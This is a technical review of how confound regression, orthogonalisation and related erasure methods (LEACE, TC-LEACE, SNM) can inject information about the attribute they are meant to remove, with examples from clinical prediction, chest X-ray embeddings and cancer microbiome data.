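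The second alternative changes the images directly. An optimisation program starts from the original photographs and adjusts their pixel values to reduce the differences between class means and between class covariances, while keeping the images close to the originals. The adjustments to an image depend on its class, so the data processing inequality does not guarantee that they add no information about the class. But a constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255, so all the images stay inside the same cube, which removes the clue that the differently shaped boxes provide.

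In the experiments, this gradient-based method slowed learning in every type of network and did not backfire. In their conclusion, Quirke and Belrose describe backfire in all the quadratic methods, which does not match their results for this one. In feedforward networks, the method often slowed learning much less than QLEACE. Quirke and Belrose suggest that some quadratic information survives. This is plausible because the program only discourages differences between classes, whereas LEACE and QLEACE remove them exactly from the data used for fitting.

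They also report that convolutional networks learned more easily after gradient-based erasure than after LEACE, and again suggest an effect like data augmentation. The reverse was true for all four networks on the scaled CIFAR-10 images, so this advantage may depend on how the analyst prepares the data. A practical drawback of gradient-based erasure is that it produces a corrected set of images but no function for correcting new ones.

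More recent work keeps the label-free approach and equalises the first two moments as a preliminary step. The strongest version of the embedding method in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. It then trains a nonlinear probe to find what remains of the attribute and edits the embeddings to weaken that signal. The probe is retrained from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe can find information that the previous one missed.

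## Regressing out confounders before clinical prediction

A confounder is a variable that is related to both a model's input and the outcome the model predicts, and that the researcher wants the model to ignore. For example, older people's brain scans differ from younger people's, and older people are more likely to have Parkinson's disease, so a model trained to detect Parkinson's from scans may learn to detect age. Medical researchers commonly try to prevent this with confound regression, which subtracts from each measurement the part that the confounder predicts.

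Here the confounder plays the part of Z, and the outcome, or target, is a separate variable Y. For each feature Xⱼ, the analyst fits a straight line to the training patients and keeps what the line does not explain:

X′ⱼ = Xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼZ)

The analyst estimates aⱼ and bⱼ from training patients only, to keep the test fair. But correcting a test patient's features requires that patient's own value of Z. The correction is therefore label-dependent, and apart from a constant it is the same as Oracle LEACE. A clinic could use it in practice, because it usually knows a new patient's age or depression score.

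If the correction injects Z into the features, the model can use Z to predict Y, because the two are related. The researcher may then credit the accurate predictions to the scans.

Researchers routinely use this method. *Julearn*, a machine-learning library with features for neuroscience, includes a ready-made tool for it. *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition* uses the method to remove age, sex, head motion and summaries of several hundred other variables from data in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

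Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) reported an early sign of this problem in data from the same source. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, they predicted the incomes of 8,556 participants from their social characteristics and mental health, treating educational qualifications as the confounder. Qualifications predict income, so removing their influence should have increased the average error. Instead, the error fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77. They suggested that the removal might have added information about qualifications, but still concluded that the method could be too conservative and would not produce spurious associations.

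### Using the target as the confounder

Hamdan and colleagues tested that suspicion with an extreme case, using the target Y itself as the confounder Z. No clinic could do this, because correcting a patient's features would require knowing the diagnosis. But a confounder matters only through what it shares with the target, so the target is the strongest possible confounder and shows the worst that could happen with a given dataset. If the removal worked, a model should predict the target less accurately afterwards.

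They first tried to predict which bank customers would take out a term deposit, using a decision tree limited to two levels of yes/no questions. Its AUROC on held-out customers rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the removal. The corrected features looked almost unchanged (their median correlation with the originals was 0.99), but the tree now relied on tiny differences in two of them.

Removing the confounder could have caused the increase either by injecting information or by revealing a signal that the confounder was masking. For example, subtracting a laboratory's effect on a blood marker can make an illness easier to see.

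To separate the two explanations, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the features:

1. Shuffle each feature across people, leaving everyone's confounder and target in place. The features now contain no real information about either.
2. Train and test a model on the shuffled features. It should do no better than chance.
3. Apply confound regression to the shuffled features, then train and test again.

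Shuffling the features leaves no masked signal to reveal, so any success in the last step must come from information that the correction injected. For the bank data, the AUROC with shuffled features was 0.48 before the correction and 0.99 after.

They then repeated the target-as-confounder experiment on ten public datasets from the UC Irvine repository, five for predicting categories and five for predicting numbers. Removing the confounder improved prediction on seven of the ten datasets for random forests, which combine many decision trees, on eight for single decision trees, on five for support vector machines with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and on seven for multilayer perceptrons. Logistic regression, a linear method, did worse, as expected.

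Real confounders are not perfectly correlated with the target, so the researchers also simulated confounders whose correlation with it ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. With a random forest, removing the confounder improved prediction on five of the ten datasets for at least one of these strengths. After removal, shuffled features gave better-than-chance predictions on nine of the datasets. Stronger confounders generally leaked more.

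### Limited precision and chance differences

The bank and heart-disease data leaked through features with few possible values, just as the shifted test scores leaked through their decimals. On the heart-disease data, a decision tree shrank from 117 nodes to 5 after confounder removal, while its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.99. The smaller tree used only tiny differences in two yes/no features taken from electrocardiograms.

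Shuffling does not stop this kind of leak, because two groups of shuffled values rarely have exactly the same mean. When the regression removes that small difference, it gives each group its own set of values. Hamdan and colleagues found that the AUROC after removal was 0.50 when a yes/no feature was perfectly balanced between the groups, but 1.00 when they swapped just two of its values within each fold of the data.

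Rounding can have the same effect when the target is a continuous number. The researchers tried to predict a random target from an unrelated feature and measured performance by R². On test data, an R² of zero means that a model does no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative R² means that it does worse. With the unrounded feature, R² was about −1 with or without removal. After rounding, removal raised it from −0.08 to 0.70. The correction moved each rounded value by an amount that depended on the person's target, so a model could predict the target from the distance to the nearest round number.

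Features can leak even when they are not rounded. With 100 random features from a skewed distribution, a random forest reached an R² of 0.23 after confounder removal, compared with −0.04 for 100 features from a normal distribution. One likely reason is that this skewed distribution has no values below zero. The correction shifts that lower limit by a different amount for each person, and a forest can combine many of these weak signals.

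A bell-shaped distribution has no sharp edge for the correction to shift. In the example with 768 coordinates, chance differences in the means revealed Z, but the attacker trained on new records. Here the model trained on the same people used to estimate the correction, and no linear trace of Z remains among them.

### An example with outliers

Larger leaks can occur when the two groups' distributions have different shapes. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in two groups of equal size, except that 5% of group B have a value of +10. An attacker's best strategy is to guess B for anyone at +10 and A for everyone else. This is right for all of group A and 5% of group B, or 52.5% of people overall.

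The outliers raise group B's mean to 0.5, while group A's is 0. To equalise the means, the analyst adds 0.25 to everyone in group A and subtracts 0.25 from everyone in group B. But most people in group B were no different from group A, so the correction pushes the two bell curves half a standard deviation apart to compensate for a few extreme values.

The attacker can now guess B for anyone below about −0.1 or at 9.75, where the outliers have moved, and A for everyone else. This is right for 64% of group A and 58% of group B, or about 61% overall. A logistic regression would still not detect the difference between the groups, but a decision tree could with only two cut-offs.

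Hamdan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with extreme values on opposite sides for the two groups. Confounder removal raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.58. With the extreme values left out of the test data, it still raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.57, so it had made ordinary records easier to classify too. In a simplified version of a house-price dataset, one group's values formed a narrow peak and the other's formed two peaks. Confounder removal moved the narrow peak into the gap between the other two.

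A more flexible regression does not solve this problem when the confounder has two values, because it would still subtract each group's mean.

### What the shuffling test misses

The shuffling test would miss the leak in the outlier example. That leak depended on how the feature was distributed within each group, which shuffling destroys. Shuffling spreads the outliers evenly between the groups, so the means differ only by chance and the correction hardly changes anyone's value.

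This happened in one of the researchers' own simulations, in which a feature and a target were related only through a yes/no confounder. Successfully removing the confounder should have brought R² to about zero, but R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42. With shuffled features, R² was about zero both before and after removal, so the test did not detect the problem. When the researchers instead shuffled values only within each confounder group, R² again rose from 0.29 to 0.42. This version is hard to use with a continuous confounder or several confounders.

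A positive result shows that the correction can inject information, but not that injection explains the whole improvement, because removing the confounder may also reveal a signal it had masked. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that nothing leaked, since injected information could make up for real signal that the correction removed. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can definitively rule out leakage.

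They distinguish the effect from collider bias, which arises when an analyst adjusts for something that both the features and the target influence. For instance, two unrelated diseases can appear to protect against each other among hospital patients, because either one is enough to put someone in hospital. Confound regression can leak without this causal pattern. In the simulation where the shuffling test missed the leakage, the confounder influenced the feature and the target, not the other way round.

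### Diagnosing ADHD from speech

In their clinical example, the researchers trained a random forest to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from others, using 6,016 speech features from recordings of 126 people. Depression often accompanies ADHD, and a useful test should detect ADHD rather than depression, so they treated scores on a depression questionnaire as a confounder, along with age, sex and education.

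Without any correction, the AUROC was 0.71. Removing all four confounders raised it to 0.86, and removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91. Yet even shuffled speech features, which contain no information about anyone's voice, gave an AUROC of 0.84 after removal of the depression score. Without that check, a researcher who expected the correction to remove a masking effect might have mistaken the higher AUROCs for evidence of a promising diagnostic tool.

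The depression score correlated at 0.61 with the ADHD diagnosis. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width in two groups of equal size, the score alone would distinguish the groups with an AUROC of about 0.86. The result with shuffled features is close to that, which suggests that the random forest had recovered most of the depression score's information about ADHD. Such a model could diagnose ADHD in people who have depression but not ADHD.

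None of the speech features had limited precision, so the researchers looked for differences in the shapes of the distributions. After the removal, the model relied most on a completely different set of ten features. In the two most important, the correction had shifted the groups apart, much as in the outlier example. A decision tree using only those two features improved from 0.61 to 0.70.

Some analysts estimate the regression from healthy participants only, so that it does not remove effects of the illness, and Julearn offers this as an option. Doing so did not prevent the leak. The AUROC still rose to 0.83, and with shuffled features it rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

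### Later evidence

*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) lists confound leakage as a separate type of error. Most of the other types come from mistakes such as letting test records influence training, but confound regression can cause leakage even when the analyst properly separates training and test data.

The 2025 study *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* used 264 features of speech from 231 healthy people to predict 66 measures of mental performance. Only two predictions had an R² above 0.1. Both were of times on the Trail Making Test, in which people connect items in order as fast as they can. These were the predictions that had improved when the researchers removed sex, age and education.

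The researchers then reran the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled speech features, applying the removal each time. The p-value is the share of these runs that predicted at least as well as the real features. A low p-value therefore means the speech features contributed something beyond what the correction injected. The table shows the results for different removal models, with test groups chosen to have a similar spread of scores.

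| Removal model | Part A: R² | Part A: p-value | Part B: R² | Part B: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| Ridge regression | 0.262 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.032 |
| Random forest | 0.057 | 0.001 | −0.171 | 0.069 |
| Extra trees | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.082 | 0.001 |

The best-looking results for part A are the least convincing. With linear regression, shuffled speech did at least as well as real speech in a fifth of the runs. Part B shows better evidence of a real link, though the researchers had chosen it as one of the two best of 66 results. The original findings would have been easy to believe because they agreed with earlier research connecting speech with mental flexibility.

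Backfire also occurs outside medicine. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) regressed superficial features of texts (the confounders) out of the scores that a language model gave those texts (the record). On a collection of sentence pairs, this made a nonlinear probe given only the score much better at recovering the answer that a classifier using superficial features would give. The probe's performance rose from 0.581 to 0.827. A nonlinear eraser removed this trace, but its output was no longer on the original scale.

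Confound regression does not always backfire. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) regressed nuisance features such as length out of scores in 13 tasks. A nonlinear probe still found a trace of them in seven tasks, but the share of score variance that the nuisance features explained fell from 20–57% to 2–11%.

### Alternatives to regressing out

Chyzhyk and colleagues proposed changing the test set instead of the features. Their method selects test participants among whom the confounder and the target are almost unrelated, and trains the model on everyone else. If the model still predicts well, the confounder can't be the reason. Because the method doesn't alter the features, it can't leak information about the confounder into them.

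Confound regression had improved predictions on the income data, but in this test those predictions were no better than chance once qualifications and income were unrelated. The test also cast doubt on brain-scan predictions of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In that dataset, age and intelligence had a correlation of −0.67. Ordinary testing gave a p-value below 0.001, but the p-value was 0.06 when age and intelligence were almost unrelated in the test group. But the method does not stop a model from using the confounder, and it needs much more data when there are several confounders.

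Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, instead put the confounder into the model. Their example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. For social reasons, men are more likely to misuse alcohol, so the network predicts more misuse for any brain that looks male. They prove that regressing sex out of the finished predictions does not generally correct this. The average prediction becomes the same for men and women, but men with more typically male brains still get higher predictions than other men.

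This is residual leakage, which would remain even if the regression injected no information about the confounder. They retrain the network's last layer with separate terms for the scan and the confounder, so that the scan term no longer has to account for the confounder's effect. They then average the predictions over all values of the confounder. The basic version subtracts nothing from the features, and the averaged prediction does not depend on the new patient's own confounder value. On brain scans with an artificially added confounder, the method performed nearly as well as a model trained on data without one.

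## Removing patient attributes from chest X-ray embeddings

Hospitals that pool chest X-rays for research can save storage and computing by sharing embeddings instead of images. But an embedding can disclose more than the hospital intends. For example, neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors cannot do. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, tried to remove such information with a method they call orthogonalisation, which is confound regression applied to embeddings, with age, sex and race as the confounders.

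### Projecting out age, sex and race

Let M be a matrix with one patient's embedding in each row, and let A be a matrix with the same patients' attributes. The corrected embeddings are

M′ = M − PM, where P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of A, and PM contains the least-squares prediction of each embedding from the patient's attributes. The method is label-dependent because Weber and colleagues correct the embeddings of new patients by calculating a new P from those patients' own ages, sexes and races.

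For one attribute with two values, this correction is the mean shift of Oracle LEACE without the overall mean added back, if the regression has a constant term. With several attributes, each patient's shift is the sum of one part for sex, one for race and one proportional to age. Weber and colleagues do not say whether they included a constant term. Without one, the correction would not generally make the group means equal, but it would still depend on each patient's attributes.

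Weber and colleagues tested the method on two large US collections of chest X-rays, with embeddings from three neural networks. For Google's CXR Foundation Model, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and for identifying Black patients it fell from 0.871 to 0.509. The average AUROC for 14 diagnostic labels fell only from 0.789 to 0.778. They concluded that it was no longer possible to recover the protected attributes.

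Every attacker was linear, so the evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. Age was predicted with linear regression, sex with logistic regression and race with multinomial regression. Equal group means are enough to defeat such attackers. Because P came from the test patients themselves, a correction with a constant term would make the means equal in the test data too.

Another of their checks was bound to pass. They trained a logistic regression to predict each illness, then regressed its raw scores on age, sex and race. Before the correction, the predicted odds of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were half as high for Black patients as for comparable white patients. Afterwards, every coefficient was 0, with a p-value of 1. A raw score is a weighted sum of the columns of M′, which are all orthogonal to the columns of A, so the coefficients would be zero for any data. Weber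 and colleagues point out that the correction works even for a single new patient, but with one patient the correction's regression fits perfectly, so the entire embedding is subtracted.

Some of the same researchers later showed that the attributes' influence can return when the model converts its raw scores into probabilities. In *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024) regressed predicted probabilities of pleural effusion on the attributes. Orthogonalisation shrank the coefficient for age from 2.24 to 0.45 and the one for being Black from −0.48 to −0.12, but both remained statistically significant.

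As a remedy, Rügamer and colleagues constrain the diagnostic model during fitting so that its predicted probabilities have zero covariance with the attributes. The method is label-free because the analyst needs the attributes only to fit the model, not to use it. They warn that some dependence on the attributes could persist.

### Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis

He and colleagues tested orthogonalisation with a nonlinear attacker. They considered a hospital that releases embeddings so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors may treat it with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray. The diagnosis is the target Y, and the tube is the attribute Z because it reveals that the patient has had an invasive treatment.

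Tubes and pneumothorax are strongly associated. In 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the 1,423 images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. A tube appeared in 39% of the images with a pneumothorax and 1% of those without one. The corresponding figures are 73% and 13% in a separate collection described in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*.

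Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube without seeing an embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation. Let π₁ = 0.881 be the share of tube patients who have a pneumothorax, and π₀ = 0.109 the share of other patients who do. Ranking patients by diagnosis alone, with ties counting as half, gives an AUROC of

½ + (π₁ − π₀)/2 = 0.886

The hospital cannot prevent this inference if it releases data that reveals the diagnosis, but it can try to limit what the embeddings disclose beyond the diagnosis. This extra disclosure is called conditional leakage, and it occurs when X′ and Z are dependent among patients with the same value of Y. He and colleagues measure it with a conditional AUROC, the chance that an attacker ranks a patient with a tube above a patient without one when both have the same diagnosis.

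### Why equal group means conflict with a useful diagnosis

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. The score would be useful, and its average would reveal nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. But it would average 0.88 among tube patients and 0.11 among the others, because pneumothorax is more common among tube patients. A correction that gives these two groups equal means on every linear score therefore rules out any score like this.

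He and colleagues prove that whenever Y and Z are associated, linearly guarded data must either lose its linear signal about the diagnosis or leak linear information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Better nonlinear erasure does not resolve the conflict. If the erased embedding X′ is completely independent of the protected attribute Z but still carries information about the diagnosis Y, it must depend on Z among patients with the same diagnosis. Such an embedding would therefore still leak information about Z to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

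He and colleagues propose a different target, which they call task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It applies the ordinary LEACE formula to two variables in place of Z:

- T₁ equals Z − P(Z = 1 | Y = 1) for patients with a pneumothorax, and 0 for everyone else.
- T₀ equals Z − P(Z = 1 | Y = 0) for patients without a pneumothorax, and 0 for everyone else.

Removing all covariance with T₁ and T₀ gives patients with and without a tube the same mean embedding within each diagnosis. The overall means can still differ, because patients with a tube more often have a pneumothorax. The hospital needs both labels to fit TC-LEACE, but then applies the same affine map to every embedding without using either label.

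### LEACE and TC-LEACE on the chest X-rays

The researchers fitted the erasers, trained the attackers and tested the attackers on separate groups of patients, and repeated this for five divisions of the data. In each division, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network as attackers and used whichever did better on validation data. For the conditional tests, the attackers also received each patient's diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a neural network trained on chest X-rays.

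| Task | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, diagnosis not given | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

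The embeddings corrected with LEACE still reveal information about the tube labels beyond what the diagnosis provides. Their conditional AUROC is 0.771, far above the 0.578 that He and colleagues had set as the upper limit of chance by shuffling the tube labels within each diagnosis. Yet the embeddings would pass two common audits. A linear probe scores 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as it must. An attacker without the diagnosis scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 that the diagnosis achieves by itself, so the embeddings seem to add nothing.

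TC-LEACE hid the tube no better than LEACE, but it preserved much more of the linear signal about the diagnosis. Most of the difference between the methods in the first row of the table comes from the permitted link between tube and diagnosis, but an auditor who looked only at that row would conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more.

LEACE mainly impaired the detection of treated pneumothoraces. A linear model's AUROC for distinguishing them from X-rays with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For untreated pneumothoraces, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Tubes had made treated cases easier to recognise than untreated ones, but forcing the group means to be equal made them harder.

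LEACE and TC-LEACE are both label-free, and the data processing inequality also holds among patients with the same diagnosis, so the conditional leakage after either correction is residual. Its exact size is uncertain because each test set had only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, and pairs that include one of those images account for about half the weight of the conditional AUROC.

TC-LEACE also had few such images to learn from. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted both erasers to the same embeddings that they released. The neural network's conditional AUROC was then 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. This suggests that TC-LEACE could hide the tube better with more data, but would still be far from hiding it completely.

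### How orthogonalisation made the tube easier to find

The researchers also tested orthogonalisation as Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2025) present it in *Preventing Sensitive Information Leakage via Post-Hoc Orthogonalization*. The method increased the leakage it was meant to prevent. The next table shows the neural network's conditional AUROC for embeddings from three models.

| Source of embeddings | Original | LEACE | Orthogonalisation |
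|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.946 |

The 95% confidence intervals for all three increases exclude zero. He and colleagues say the increases occur because orthogonalisation subtracts the whole difference between the groups, including the part that exists only because patients with tubes more often have a pneumothorax.

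To see how this happens, suppose one coordinate of the embedding carries information only about the diagnosis. Its mean is 2 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without, and its standard deviation is 1 within each group. This difference would give an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting pneumothorax, about what the neural network achieved on the original embeddings.

The coordinate averages 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 among tube patients and 0.11 × 2 = 0.22 among the others. Orthogonalisation subtracts each group's mean:

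| Patients | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 2 | 0.24 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 2 | 1.78 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 0 | −1.76 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 0 | −0.22 |

Both groups now have an overall mean of zero. But within each diagnosis, tube patients now average 1.54 lower than the others, where before the correction there was no difference. If the values follow bell curves, an attacker who knows the diagnosis and treats low values as a sign of a tube has a conditional AUROC of Φ(1.54/√2), or about 0.86, up from 0.50 before the correction.

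For an attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis, the correction instead makes the tube harder to detect. Ranking patients by this coordinate gives an AUROC for the tube of about 0.82 before the correction and 0.52 after it. So whether the correction backfires can depend on what else the attacker knows.

LEACE would delete this coordinate and the diagnosis information it carries. TC-LEACE would leave it unchanged, because its mean is the same for patients with the same diagnosis whether or not they have a tube. The conditional AUROC would stay at 0.50 in either case.

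Real embeddings also contain direct signs of the tube. Suppose that a pneumothorax changes the mean embedding by d and a tube changes it by τ, whatever the diagnosis. The difference between the group means is then

δ = τ + βd, where β = π₁ − π₀

After orthogonalisation, the mean embedding for a given diagnosis and tube status is

E[X′ | Y, Z] = constant + d(Y − βZ)

The correction replaces the original tube signal τ with −βd. This new signal lies along the direction that carries the diagnosis, and its size depends on how strongly the diagnosis is associated with the tube and how clearly the diagnosis shows in the embedding. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.77, the same shift of 2 would give a conditional AUROC of only 0.56. Orthogonalisation should therefore leak less in this way when the attribute is only weakly associated with the diagnosis.

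If the embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance in every group, a logistic regression that also takes the diagnosis as an input could find this trace. Weber and colleagues' attackers did not have the diagnosis, so they could have missed such a trace even if it was linear.

Sampling error may have added to the leak, as in the example of a shift estimated from noise. Each data split had about 820 images with a tube available for fitting. If He and colleagues estimated δ from those images and about 10,000 others, random errors across 768 features would push the groups apart by about one standard deviation. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the association.

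He and colleagues ran exploratory orthogonalisation tests after the main experiment, on a single pair of diagnosis and attribute. They gave the attacker the diagnosis and report no orthogonalisation results for an attacker without it. Giving the attacker the diagnosis is realistic for embeddings that a hospital releases with diagnoses as training data, but less so for new patients whose diagnosis the recipient is supposed to predict.

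### Weaker associations in face photographs

He and colleagues repeated the comparison of LEACE and TC-LEACE on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, to see how the strength of the association affects the results. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one attribute as the permitted target and the other as the one to hide. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684. None of these attributes is really sensitive, but the pairs cover far more cases than the hospital data.

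LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the amount by which the conditional AUROC exceeds 0.5. On average, an attacker without the target label had an AUROC 0.003 above the conditional AUROC. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, the gap was 0.008 to 0.010. Testing conditionally therefore made little difference for most of these pairs, unlike for the chest tube.

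The benefit of TC-LEACE was also concentrated in the strongly associated pairs, where it removed about two thirds of the main loss that LEACE caused for linear models. That loss comes from comparing people who differ in the attribute to be hidden. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE's conditional AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's.

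### Auditing a release for a particular task

He and colleagues recommend that a data holder report the conditional AUROC of nonlinear attackers, with a separate AUROC for each diagnosis because an average can hide a group of patients whose attribute is easy to infer. The report should also give the AUROC of the diagnosis alone. An attacker who beats that figure shows that the embeddings leak something beyond the diagnosis, though failing to beat it does not rule out such a leak, as the LEACE results show.

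They also suggest estimating how much predictive performance LEACE will remove before using it. The data holder measures how well a linear model predicts the target from the original embeddings within each attribute group, then calculates the loss that equal group means would cause. On CelebA, these estimates explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the measured loss. On the chest X-rays, the estimated loss was 0.146, higher than the measured loss of 0.128 because LEACE made the group means only approximately equal for new patients.

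When the permitted target is strongly associated with the attribute, they advise erasing within each value of the target rather than subtracting the overall group difference. This requires enough records for every combination of target and attribute, and the hospital data barely had enough. Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE protects against nonlinear attackers. A hospital worried about such attackers would also need either a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target, which He and colleagues do not provide, or controls such as restricted access and data use agreements.

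## Normalising cancer data while preserving the diagnosis

The hospital in the chest-tube example wanted to hide an attribute. Researchers who pool data from many hospitals often want to preserve one, the diagnosis (Z), while removing batch effects, which are differences caused by each site's equipment and procedures. The same mechanism applies here, because a correction that depends on where a sample came from can add information about its diagnosis.

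The best-known case concerns microbes in tumours. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and Zhu (2020) searched for microbial DNA and RNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of genetic sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. They counted the fragments, or reads, that matched each genus of bacteria, archaea or viruses, then trained models to distinguish each cancer type from all the others. Most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate. They concluded that nearly every cancer type has distinctive microbes, detectable even in blood, and some of the researchers founded a company to develop tests.

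Accuracy is a weak measure here because each cancer type is rare in the collection. Adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, accounts for 0.44% of samples, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 99.6% accurate. An early critique, *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023), examined the models built on the most strictly filtered data and found that only five of the 33 were significantly more accurate than always giving the more common answer. The adrenocortical model was one of the five, and it detected 96% of the cases.

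### Voom and supervised normalisation

Eight centres had sequenced the samples, using different machines and methods, and the raw counts differed visibly between them. To remove these differences, Poore and colleagues used two tools designed for measuring the activity of genes. In outline, the procedure has three steps:

1. Voom converts each count to a logarithm of reads per million, v = log₂(10⁶ × (count + 0.5)/(total + 1)), where the total is the number of microbial reads in the sample. The 0.5 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.
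2. Supervised normalisation of microarrays (SNM) fits a linear model for each genus to all the samples at once: v = α + β + γ + error. Here β is the effect of a biological variable that the analyst wants to keep, and γ is the combined effect of the technical variables.
3. SNM subtracts only the estimated technical effect, so the corrected value is v′ = v − γ̂.

The model includes β to avoid attributing real biological differences to the hospitals. But β and γ are hard to separate when hospitals supply different kinds of samples.

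Even the first step gives zeros different values in different samples. A count of zero becomes about −1 in a sample with a million microbial reads and about 2.3 in a sample with 100,000. For their most strictly filtered data, Poore and colleagues also used quantile normalisation, which gives every sample the same overall distribution of values and so should bring the zeros closer together.

### The variable that the procedure preserved

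The main analysis preserved sample type, which had seven values, such as primary tumour, normal tissue and blood. Poore and colleagues explain that they could not use cancer type instead because some cancers had been sequenced at only one centre, which made the effects of cancer and centre impossible to separate. The normalisation was meant to remove the effects of the sequencing centre, the sequencing platform, whether DNA or RNA had been sequenced, how the tissue had been preserved, and which of 191 sites had supplied it.

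Withholding the cancer type does not keep it out of the corrected data. To subtract γ̂, the analyst must know each sample's centre, supplying site and other technical details. If B stands for these details and the fitted effects are treated as fixed, the corrected record is a function of X and B, so the data processing inequality gives

I(X′; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(B; Z | X)

The last term is the information that the technical details add about the cancer type, beyond what the sample already provides. It can be large when centres and hospitals specialise in particular cancers. Suppose a hospital supplies mostly adrenal tumours and its fitted effect for some virus is 0.003. Subtracting 0.003 from all its samples marks them as coming from that hospital, and therefore as probable adrenal tumours, even if none contains the virus.

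The blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) uses simulated counts to show a related problem. It divides 200 samples into four batches and gives each sample a fictitious disease label unrelated to its microbes. When the labels are random, SNM removes the batch effects without creating a difference between the diseases. In a second test, the labels depend on the batch, with disease A in every sample from two batches and disease B in about five in six samples from the other two. After SNM, these samples cluster by disease.

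In that simulation, SNM preserved the disease label, whereas in TCGA it preserved sample type. The author acknowledged this difference after a member of Poore's team pointed it out, but found that sample type was also strongly associated with hospital. For example, metastatic tumours came disproportionately from a few sites.

Poore and colleagues did preserve the diagnosis in a smaller study of blood plasma from 100 cancer patients and 69 people without cancer. They used SNM to remove the effects of age and sex while keeping those of disease type, which the models then had to predict. To check whether this adjustment was needed, they compared results using the real ages and sexes with results using randomly swapped ones, and found highly significant differences. Leakage could also produce such differences, because swapping breaks the link between disease and age or sex.

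### Distinct values for samples with no reads

*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared the raw counts with the normalised values. In the adrenocortical model for the strictly filtered data, the most important feature was Hepandensovirus, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans. Its raw count was zero in all 79 adrenocortical samples and in every other sample in the collection except one, which had two reads. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the same value, 3.078874655.

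Only 77 samples of other kinds were at or below that value. Diagnosing adrenocortical carcinoma in every sample in that range would therefore identify 90% of the cases, and nearly half of the positive diagnoses would be correct.

Two more examples involve telling tumours from normal tissue:

- Thiorhodospira, a genus of bacteria, was the top feature for chromophobe kidney cancer in several models. Of 92 tumour and normal samples, 85 had no reads of it and seven had one read each, four of them tumours and three normal. After normalisation, the tumours and normal samples had almost completely separate ranges of values.
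- Mulikevirus was the top feature for head and neck cancer. None of the 906 samples from these patients contained any reads of it, but the normalised values were higher for the vast majority of the 693 tumours than for the 70 samples of normal tissue.

SNM preserved the sample-type variable, which includes whether a sample is tumour or normal, so these two examples can't be dismissed on the grounds that SNM had no access to cancer type.

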